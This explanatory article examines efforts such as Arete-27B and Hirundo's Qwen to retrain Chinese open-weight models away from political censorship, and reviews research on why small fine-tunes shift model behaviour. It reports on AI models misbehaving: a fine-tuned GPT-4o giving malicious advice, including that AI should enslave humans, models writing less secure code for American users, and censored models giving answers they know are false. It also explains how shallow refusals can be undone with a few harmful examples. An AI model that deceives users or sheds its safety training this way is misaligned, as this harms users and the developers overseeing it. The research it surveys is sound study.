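On 2 October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported on political censorship in Qwen. The model had been downloaded more than three billion times, and US companies such as Airbnb and Uber use it. Hirundo, the company that had worked on a small DeepSeek model the year before, announced a "Westernized" version of Qwen. The original model did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

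Hirundo modified Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights that uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It reported that state-aligned answers fell from 89.8% to 2.8%. The company calls its general approach unlearning, which aims to remove a particular behaviour or piece of knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest alone. Hirundo's figures cover only the model's answers, so they don't establish that the behaviour was removed from the model itself.

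CBS News put its own questions to the original Qwen. The results support Hirundo's account of the problem but cannot confirm how well the retraining worked.

The starting figure of 89.8% depends on which questions were asked. A tester who collects questions that the model is known to answer badly will get a high starting figure, and almost any change will then look large. The figure therefore doesn't show that Qwen gives state-aligned answers to nine in ten questions about China, or to nine in ten questions overall.

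### Arete-27B

The most ambitious claim comes from Nous Research, a company in Austin, Texas. In November 2026 it released Arete-27B, a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The company says its aim is to reinforce "Western values on a Chinese-trained model". That goes further than stopping censorship and raises the separate question of whose values should replace the old ones.

Nous trained the model on about 52.8 million tokens of data, going through it twice, with the American open-weight model Inkling as the teacher. The test had 803 prompts in seven categories. A Russian news report, *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, lists the categories as freedom of speech, ideology, the free market, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. Some of these are far from the usual tests about Taiwan and Tiananmen, and people in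 Western countries disagree about questions in several of them, such as how far governments should regulate markets.

Nous reported two main results:

| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Arete-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing propaganda | 22% | 1% |
| Factual score, out of 5 | 2.32 | 2.98 |

If each prompt produced one answer, the first row corresponds to about 177 answers before retraining and eight afterwards. That fall is far too large to be chance, but because eight is a small number, the true rate after retraining for questions of this kind could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 2%.

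The meaning of the percentage is less clear. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* describes it as the share of answers containing propaganda, while the Russian report describes it as the share containing restrictions. A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen massacre, for example, is a restriction, whereas a fluent defence of the army's actions is propaganda. Neither report identifies who or what judged the answers, or defines the points on the five-point scale. An AI judge's own leanings would influence its ratings, which matters particularly in categories such as ideology, where there is often no agreed correct answer.

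Retraining eliminated about 95% of the answers counted as propaganda but raised the factual score only a quarter of the way from its original level to a perfect 5. The score rose from 46% to 60% of the maximum if the scale starts at 0, or from 33% to just under 50% of the available range if it starts at 1.

An answer can be free of propaganda and still be inaccurate. If a model dates Taiwan's first direct presidential election to 1992 instead of 1996, the answer is wrong even though it repeats no official position. A vague answer that avoids every disputed fact may also be free of propaganda but give the user very little information.

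Both reports state that Arete's results were in line with those of the Western models in the same test, but neither gives those models' scores. This omission matters most for accuracy, where Arete scored 2.98. That is a respectable result if good Western models averaged about 3, since the scale would then be strict. If they averaged 4.5, Arete was still much less accurate than they were, even though it had stopped repeating propaganda.

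Nous did not remove the behaviour completely. The remaining 1% would matter little if it were isolated phrases scattered over many subjects. But the categories average about 115 prompts each, so eight bad answers in a category of that size would be 7% of its total. The overall figure would then understate the problem for a company whose product deals mainly with that subject.

### The amount of data and its cost

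Nous emphasises how small its training set was compared with Qwen's pretraining. The comparison needs a figure for pretraining, and Alibaba has published one for Qwen3, an earlier generation of the family: about 36 trillion tokens. Using that for Qwen3.8-27B gives

52.8 million ÷ 36 trillion ≈ 0.0000015, or 0.00015%

The retraining set therefore contained about one token for every 680,000 in pretraining. Retraining went through the set twice, for a total of 105.6 million tokens, or about one for every 340,000 in pretraining. If Alibaba used more text to pretrain Qwen3.8 than Qwen3, the share is even smaller.

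The computing cost can be estimated in the same way. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, this gives

6 × 27 billion weights × 105.6 million tokens ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform almost 10¹⁵ such operations a second, although training typically achieves less than half of that. At 40% of the maximum, the run would take a single chip about 12 hours and cost less than $40 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

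The real project must have cost more, because a model of this size needs several chips during training, developers rarely succeed on the first attempt, and Nous also had to generate, select and check the training answers and run the tests. Even so, computing power is no longer a serious obstacle to retraining a model with 27 billion weights. The China Media Project warned in early 2025 that expense gave companies a reason not to retrain. Expense is still a more plausible reason for a very large model such as DeepSeek-R1, and for the human work of deciding what a good answer is and checking answers in several languages.

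### Is the bias only a thin layer?

Cybernews quotes Nous as claiming that the bias "is applied late, it is applied thin", and that fifty million tokens remove it without disturbing anything underneath. Because so little data was needed, Nous concludes that "the values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away".

Part of this claim is well supported, namely that a Chinese model's refusals are not permanent. A small, deliberate training set greatly changed the answers that Nous measured, and the results for R1 1776 and Hirundo's Qwen support the same conclusion.

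The claim that the bias is introduced after pretraining is doubtful as a general explanation, because work by Waight and colleagues suggests that some of it may come from state media in the pretraining text. Nous's result does not rule this out, since later training can change a model's answers wherever the bias came from.

The size of the retraining set relative to pretraining is also a poor measure of how superficial the bias was. Pretraining teaches a model grammar, facts, programming and much else, and only a tiny part of it concerns Chinese politics. It would be better to compare the data needed to remove the bias with the data Alibaba used to introduce it. Nous needed five times as much data as Alibaba if Alibaba used ten million tokens of political examples in post-training, but only about a hundredth as much if Alibaba used five billion. The retraining set would equal 0.00015% of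 the pretraining data in both cases.

The leaning in Qwen also appears to be broad. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models both to refuse sensitive questions and to give positive information on anything related to China. This could affect answers about Chinese cities, companies or infrastructure, where developers may not think to check for censorship. The positive slant may be no harder to remove than refusals, but a developer has to notice it first, then include it in both the training data and the test.

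The claim about "any open model" is a large generalisation from one model of moderate size. If it is correct, it also applies to Arete, so someone who preferred the Chinese government's position could download Arete and train that position back into it.

### What the makers' tests can miss

The developers of these models chose the training data, the test questions and usually the method of judging. Even without any manipulation, a problem they overlooked in training will tend to be missing from the test too. The test therefore tends to cover the problems they have already worked on, where the model scores highest.

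The choice of questions also makes the figures impossible to compare. Rates fell from 22% to 1% for Qwen3.8 in Nous's test, from 89.8% to 2.8% for Qwen3.6 in Hirundo's, and from about 85% to 0% for DeepSeek-R1 in Perplexity's. The two Qwen models are closely related, so most of the fourfold difference between their starting rates probably comes from the questions and from what each tester counted. The final rates therefore can't be used to rank the retraining methods.

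Rewording a question is only a weak test of whether the training generalized. A model trained on answers about the Tiananmen massacre may do well when the same question is reworded, do less well on a censored protest absent from the training data, and fail when the subject comes up during an unrelated task. Nbeerbower's check for overlapping words addresses only the first of these cases.

In *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive*, Buntz (2026) asked an unmodified Qwen3.5-9B whether Taiwan or mainland China produces better oolong tea. The model's written reasoning began with the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, followed by a plan to avoid the phrase "Taiwanese tea". Its answer placed the Taiwanese city of Taichung in southern China. A retrained model might answer every direct question about Taiwan's status well and still respond this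 way, because a list of political questions is unlikely to include one about tea.

Insecure code is a more serious case. Nous cites, as one reason for retraining Qwen, studies in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt indicated that they were working for an American organisation. Cybernews mentions one such study by the US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which found the effect in some Chinese models under certain conditions. None of Nous's seven categories covers code security. Fewer propaganda-like answers about democracy would be weak evidence that the retraining had also fixed this problem, since the two behaviours may have different causes.

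An independent test would need questions that the retrained model's developer has never seen, including indirect ones, and judges that the developer did not choose. It would report results in Chinese and English separately, and measure refusals, framing and factual accuracy separately too. It would also help to compare the model with a copy of the original retrained on the same amount of non-political text. If that copy's political answers also changed, part of the effect would come from retraining in general, or from imitating a different teacher model's style, rather than from the political content of the data.

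### The cost in other abilities

Retraining can damage a model, because changing the weights behind one behaviour may disturb others that depend on them. The best figures are for R1 1776. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that Perplexity compared it with the original on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), DROP (a test of reading and simple arithmetic) and two mathematics tests. Three of the four scores differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The fourth, on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition for high-school students, fell from 80.96% to 79.8%. That is about a third of one problem and may well be chance.

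Microsoft likewise reported that MAI-DS-R1 kept R1's reasoning ability. Nous claims that Arete retained its agentic capabilities, meaning its ability to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. Cybernews repeats the claim without scores, so it is hard to tell whether "retained" means no measurable loss or only a small one.

General tests of knowledge and mathematics would miss some kinds of damage. Retraining a model mostly on English answers could make its Chinese less natural, which matters to customers who chose the model for its Chinese. Training a model to answer questions it used to refuse might also make it more willing to help with dangerous requests. Microsoft's 110,000 safety examples addressed this risk, and nbeerbower's small test scores safety as well as political answers. If every training example about China criticises its government, the model may learn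 to do so even when the facts do not justify it, and a test that only counts pro-government propaganda would record this as a success.

The table covers the main attempts and separates the makers' results from what others found. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has also tested retrained Qwen models. Its work is mainly relevant to whether the old behaviour is gone or only hidden.

| Model | Original model | Retraining data | Maker's result | Independent check |
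|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B (January 2025) | Qwen2.5-32B | About 17,000 reasoning examples, not aimed at political bias | No political result | Yes, on a few questions: China Media Project found the official line on Taiwan in Chinese and English |
| R1 1776 (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | Answers to 40,000 prompts on about 300 topics | Censored answers from about 85% to 0% | Yes, on a few questions: China Media Project found more nuance in English and little change in Chinese |
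| MAI-DS-R1 (April 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | About 350,000 examples on biased topics and 110,000 on safety | Responded to 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics | Maker's own figure |
| Hirundo's Qwen (October 2026) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Amount not stated | State-aligned answers from 89.8% to 2.8% | Maker's own figure; CBS News questioned the original model |
| Arete-27B (November 2026) | Qwen3.8-27B | About 52.8 million tokens, two passes | Propaganda from 22% to 1%; factual score from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5 | Maker's own figures |

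## Why can a little fine-tuning change so much behaviour?

A retraining set as small as Arete-27B's can change many answers because the model already has most of what it needs to produce the new ones. Much of the research behind this explanation is about models refusing dangerous requests, and only a few studies test political censorship directly.

### Choosing among things already learned

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style to use with people. A pretrained model can continue a news report, a forum quarrel or a government press release. Post-training makes a helpful assistant's style the default. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to teach that style. *LIMA* therefore used only 1,000 prompts and responses,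 with varied prompts but a consistent response style.

Later work supports the hypothesis more strongly for style than for skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while performance on tasks such as mathematics kept improving as the researchers added more examples.

Part of the disagreement came from vague terms, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, instead measured how much information someone has to add to a model before it reaches a given score:

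*C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = length of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on task *T*, given the weights *θ*

The program can contain instructions, compressed training examples or an adapter. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, and their figures are upper limits.

The programs they found were very short. Without one, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised one of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. The ability itself came from pretraining. The researchers could raise a smaller Olmo model to 67.6% after pretraining, but only to 1.1% when its weights were random.

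Post-training then made the ability much easier to access. The pretrained version of the smaller model needed about five million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the post-trained version improved little beyond about 10,000 bits. The post-training data included practice material for the same test, which may explain some of this difference.

The tasks in this study were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so applying the result to political answers is an extrapolation. It is plausible for a model pretrained on web text from many countries, because that text will include several descriptions of Taiwan. A developer can make a different one of these descriptions more likely with far less data than it would take to teach the model about Taiwan.

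### The first words of an answer

The opening of an answer strongly influences the rest. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the simplest part of what post-training had changed and added it to a pretrained model. In one example, the model began its answer with "To find" and worked through the problem in steps instead of answering at once. The paper found that most of what post-training had added was in the first positions of an answer.

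Whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a post-trained model from Meta. It began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the pretrained version, which nobody had trained to refuse, start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because the model had learned in pretraining that a refusal usually follows this kind of apology.

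Post-training can make a model look safe just by making it likely to open its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested for this by comparing the pretrained and post-trained models' next-token probabilities at each point in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. If an answer doesn't open with a refusal, the post-trained model tends to continue it much as the pretrained one would.

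The usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers put the refusal at the start, and have no natural reason to write an answer that begins by helping and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so training rarely corrects how it would continue one.

The same concentration makes the behaviour easy to undo. Fine-tuning on example answers, like pretraining, minimises the sum of −log *p* over tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. A token given a probability of 50% adds about 0.7 to this sum, while one given 0.1% adds about 6.9. A model that normally refuses gives a very low probability to the first words of a direct answer, but once the answer is under way, the next words are fairly predictable. Fine-tuning therefore makes its largest corrections to the opening,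 where post-training had put most of the refusal. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates of the weights.

Qi's team studied models from 2023 and 2024, but newer work has found a similar concentration elsewhere. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and identified the 50 tokens whose probabilities differed most on harmful questions. The paper proposes protecting a model's safety training by limiting how much fine-tuning can change its confidence in such tokens.

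*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model that refuses only at the start of an answer can still recognise harmful content later on, because signs of that recognition persist in its internal calculations throughout the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that developers can train refusals that reach further into an answer by changing the order of the training examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, safety training lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3 under the usual method and 9.0 under the new one. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely under the usual method and about 8,000 times less likely under the new one. Shallow refusals are thus a result of how developers have trained models so far, and some developers may choose to make later models harder to change.

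A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen massacre may well depend on its first few words in the same way. But a state-aligned answer has no standard opening, and its slant can lie in the choice of facts throughout. Few-token alignment therefore explains the loss of refusals better than it explains any change in framing. This may be one reason R1 1776 stopped refusing but, in Chinese, still gave Beijing's position on Taiwan.

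### A thin layer over intact abilities

Researchers have also looked inside models to see what happens to abilities that fine-tuning seems to remove. Fine-tuning might delete the ability, add something that changes its output, or make the model rely on another ability instead. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023) used very small artificial models so they would know in advance which abilities each one had.

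One of these models counted how often a certain letter appeared in a string. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to count a second letter, using data in which the second letter always appeared a fixed number of times more than the first. A model can get every training example right by keeping its old count and adding a constant. They found that fine-tuning in their experiments usually made minimal changes like this, which they call *wrappers*, and rarely altered the underlying ability.

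Three kinds of test supported this. Removing a few weights or artificial neurons could restore the old behaviour. A simple statistical model could recover the answers the original model would have given by reading the fine-tuned model's internal numerical values. A little further training on the old task restored the ability far faster than a model would learn it from scratch.

These were toy models, and counting letters is much simpler than describing a country's politics. Jain and colleagues found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories. Those models are more realistic but still very different from a commercial system. The fine-tuning they studied also made small adjustments at each step, so the findings may not apply to continued pretraining on a trillion tokens.

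If the finding does hold for large models, the original developer's censorship may be a thin layer that a downstream developer can disable by retraining, leaving the model's knowledge available. But the downstream developer's correction may be equally thin, with the old behaviour intact beneath it. The model would give the same good answers in a test whether the censorship had been disabled or only covered over.

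### What censored models still know

The best evidence that censored models keep the facts they deny comes from Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They started with 960 questions on 12 subjects that China censors, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They chose the questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and kept 90 for the main test. To compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include, they collected answers from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, and had another model check them.

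The Qwen models often gave false answers but sometimes gave a correct one when the researchers repeated a question, which suggested that the models had the information. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples of honest behaviour that had nothing to do with the censored subjects. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it.

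The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Examples written by the censored models themselves generally worked better than those written by a Western model, so the facts didn't come from the Western model either.

The censored models could also identify their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the Qwen models judged its accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Giving a false answer and judging it false must therefore involve partly separate processes, and the censorship training had affected how the models answered much more than how they judged answers.

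Cyberey and Evans reached a similar conclusion by examining the internal calculations of small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. These models normally write out their reasoning before answering, but they skipped this step on 60% to 75% of politically sensitive prompts, compared with about 5% or fewer of harmful prompts. The researchers linked this behaviour to a specific pattern of internal activity. When they weakened that pattern, the models gave information they had otherwise withheld.

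Both studies fit the idea of a layer over intact knowledge, but the 73% figure does not mean that Qwen3 has learned roughly three-quarters of what China censors. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully to questions they always refused, so they partly selected for knowledge the models had kept. No method in the study eliminated false answers. The model may never have learned the missing facts, may still be suppressing them, or may just not have mentioned them.

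Fine-tuning with no political purpose can also change how much a model censors. In the same study, fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples made the Qwen models more truthful about the censored subjects, but truthfulness fell when the answers to the same chat questions came from a DeepSeek model. These comparisons are weak evidence because they used only the ten questions set aside for development. Even so, a company that fine-tunes a Chinese model for customer service may change its political answers without trying to, and whether they become more or less truthful may depend on where the training answers came from.

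### How narrow training can spread

Training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others that seem unrelated. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case, which they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw.

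The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. When asked for its thoughts on AI, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it told a user who was unhappy with her husband to hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means that a model behaves in harmful ways its developer did not intend.

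The control experiments show what kind of training makes a model broadly malicious. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intention implied by an answer matters as well as its content. Secretly giving users dangerous code suggests a wish to harm them that is absent when a teacher supplies the same code on request.

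One likely reason is that fine-tuning can strengthen patterns the model learned in pretraining. The pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, including villains, swindlers and people who give reckless advice. If the model already has an internal pattern for such a character, strengthening it makes thousands of bad answers more likely at once. Learning to give bad answers only to programming requests would take a more specific change. Fine-tuning tends to make the simpler change, so the character affects answers on every subject.

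Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance caused the same broad change as insecure code, usually to a greater extent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused this change. They then used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million features, and looked for those that had become more active. A feature they call the "toxic persona" had the strongest influence. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them.

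Three studies from 2026 support this account in different ways:

- In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the researchers blocked a small group of internal patterns associated with such characters throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random patterns left it at 27.5%.
- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four open-weight models and searched a million pretraining documents for text linked to the relevant features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.
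- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow training, using its internal activity from before that training.

Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained. The effect therefore does not require post-training, which again suggests that it comes from pretraining.

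### How common is it, and how easily does it reverse?

Researchers disagree about how often emergent misalignment occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from the DeepSeek and Qwen families and with more than 200 billion weights. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found it in a smaller open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Differences in training data may explain part of the disagreement, as Wang's results suggest, and so may differences in scoring. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers. It also describes the reason for such broad effects as still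 contested, so the account based on characters is well supported but not settled.

Findings also conflict on whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early prevented this in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance. Betley and colleagues, who followed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through training, concluded that simply stopping early would not work reliably. A downstream developer can at least test behaviour unrelated to the task at several points during training, as well as at the end.

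Wang and colleagues reversed the change with very little data. They took the model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. About 200 examples, a thirtieth of the 6,000 in Betley's original training set, fully suppressed the misaligned answers. Harmless data on an unrelated subject could also reverse misalignment. This easy recovery suggests that the earlier good behaviour had remained available, as the old abilities did in Jain's small models. Likewise, the 200 examples may have suppressed the malicious character without removing it.

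None of these experiments trained a model on political views, so they don't show whether removing Chinese censorship would make a model malicious. They show that a model can learn something more general than the answers in its training set. The honesty training in the study of censored Qwen models looks like a helpful version of the same process, since examples on unrelated subjects made the models more truthful about China. A set of uniformly angry or one-sided political answers could affect behaviour just as broadly, for example by making the model more combative about subjects unrelated to China.

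### Knowledge the model never had

The argument so far holds only if the model already has what the downstream developer wants. If it lacks facts, such as the history of a protest movement, the developer has to supply them, and more missing facts require more data. A few hundred bytes may be enough to change how a model uses the information it already has, but they are too few to add that history.

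Retraining can still add knowledge. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that post-training for reasoning helped models learn and use information from after their pretraining ended. But the developer has to know what is missing and find reliable text about it, whereas honesty training worked without any text on the censored subjects.

Viewpoints are harder to check than facts. Casademunt and colleagues could compare an answer with a list of facts, but no such list exists for the right emphasis in an account of Taiwan's status. The Chinese and English web text used to train a large model probably contains several competing accounts, so fine-tuning can make the model more likely to give a different one. That is less certain in a language like Uyghur, which has little text online apart from state media. A model may have learned a fact from English text while its Uyghur training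 text contains almost no critical discussion of it. Fine-tuning the model to be more open would then remove a restriction on expressing a viewpoint it has had little chance to learn in Uyghur.

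## What survives fine-tuning, and why?

Fine-tuning can quickly change the answers a developer targets, but the model usually keeps many of its other original tendencies. In some experiments, researchers have traced these tendencies to pretraining, while in others they have attributed most of the positions a model expresses to post-training. Much of this disagreement arises because the later training addressed the measured behaviour in some experiments but not in others.

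### The pull of the starting model

A short derivation gives the exact effect of the KL penalty, the usual brake on movement away from the starting model. For one question, let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, *p*(*y*) the new model's probability of giving it, and *r*(*y*) the reward for it. The goal is to maximise

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)]

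where the sums run over all possible answers and the second sum is the KL divergence. Now define another set of probabilities,

*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes them add up to 1. Solving this definition for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the first expression turns it into

*β* log *Z* − *β* × KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first term does not depend on the new model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The best possible new model therefore has the probabilities *q*, so its probability for each answer is proportional to the starting model's probability of that answer times exp(reward/*β*).

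Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward for B is higher by 1. With *β* = 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of B by exp(2), or about 7.4. B rises to about 45%, so the model still gives A more often, even though B earns the higher reward. With *β* = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000, and B rises above 99.9%. The developer may have chosen *β* only to protect the model's fluency, but the choice also affects whether the old answer survives.

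If both answers earn the same reward, the multiplier is 1 and the split stays at 90 to 10, whatever the value of *β*. A second round of training multiplies the probabilities again, but two answers that earn equal rewards in both rounds keep their original odds.

The formula assumes that training reaches the best possible result and that the model can adjust its answers to each question separately. Real training usually stops earlier. A real model also uses the same weights for every question, so training on some questions changes the answers to others, as happens in emergent misalignment. The 90-to-10 split survives only if the rest of the training doesn't change it. The formula does not apply to fine-tuning on example answers, which normally lacks the penalty that the formula assumes.

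*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tested how far preference training moves a model's political positions. For each of 9,453 prompts, the researchers had a model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They then used the pairs to train a small Llama 3 model that had already learned from example answers. One method was PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that includes the penalty. On immigration, the share of supportive answers did not change when the training favoured support, and fell by only 2 percentage points when it favoured opposition. Lowering *β* allowed larger changes, as the formula predicts.

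Other methods gave different results with the same data. DPO learns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model, but uses the starting model as a reference. It increased support by 53 points when the training favoured support, which was already the model's leaning, but moved the model only partway when the training favoured opposition. SimPO, which does not refer to the starting model, increased support by only 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to its training signal, which fades once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. The penalty is therefore only one reason old positions persist.

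### What the reward misses and what it brings in

Most preference data provides little signal for changing a model's political positions. Bhatia and colleagues examined two widely used public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Training on UltraFeedback raised the share of supportive answers about abortion by 5 to 11 points, depending on the method. The paper describes such changes as minimal, but support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. Nobody had chosen the direction of either change. A company that uses a standard preference dataset to make a model more helpful cannot count on the data to correct a political slant.

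The reward can also bring in its own values. Developers usually make a reward model, the model that scores answers, by retraining an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined 10 leading open reward models, each built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked each model 54 versions of a question, such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary. They then looked up the scores for words from two lists that psychologists use. One list covers agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, with words like "success" and "capability". The other covers communion, or relationships with other people, with words like "love" and "friends".

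The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens for a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency. For a Llama-based model, 3.67 were about communion and 2.33 about agency. One developer trained a reward model from each family on the same preference data, and the Gemma-based one still scored "Love" highest while the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest.

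Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original models, including versions that had only been pretrained. They also trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed at first but stopped about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 preference pairs. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. That was not enough for a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen, which differed from both of the others. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved the leaning too.

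These experiments measured one-word answers and the scores they received, not how an assistant trained on those scores would discuss politics or family life. But they show that a downstream developer can reintroduce the original leanings through the reward. If the developer makes both the assistant and the reward model from the same Chinese or American model, *p*₀ and *r* in the formula may lean the same way.

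### Does pretraining or post-training matter more?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether biases transfer from pretraining to the finished model. Some found human-like reasoning errors in models that had only been pretrained, which suggested that pretraining was the source. Others found stronger biases after instruction fine-tuning, including some that the pretrained models had not shown. These studies generally compared finished models that differed in several ways at once, so they could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

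In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction datasets and on each other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds (settings that change the order of the data and some starting values), which produced 12 models. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, which makes a treatment with a 90% survival rate seem better than one with a 10% mortality rate. These biases are consistent tendencies that developers rarely set out to train, although they are not political values.

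The 12 models resembled each other more when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are completely separate, was 0.104 for groups with the same pretrained model, 0.028 for groups with the same fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Even 0.104 is low, so models with the same pretraining still varied a lot. The same pattern appeared in one bias, people's tendency to accept an argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion. For valid arguments, this bias was −0.32 in the original fine-tuned OLMo and 0.50 in the original fine-tuned T5, on a scale from −1 to 1. After the data swap, most OLMo-based models stayed negative and most T5-based models stayed positive.

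OLMo and T5 have different architectures, so part of the difference may come from architecture rather than pretraining text. The fine-tuning also used low-rank adapters, which might leave more of the original model in place. To address the second concern, Itzhak and colleagues analysed versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, and found the same pattern.

A more direct way to test the effect of pretraining text is to change the text and keep everything else the same. This is expensive because each change requires pretraining a new model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion weights. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems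 behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would help it gain power or avoid being shut down.

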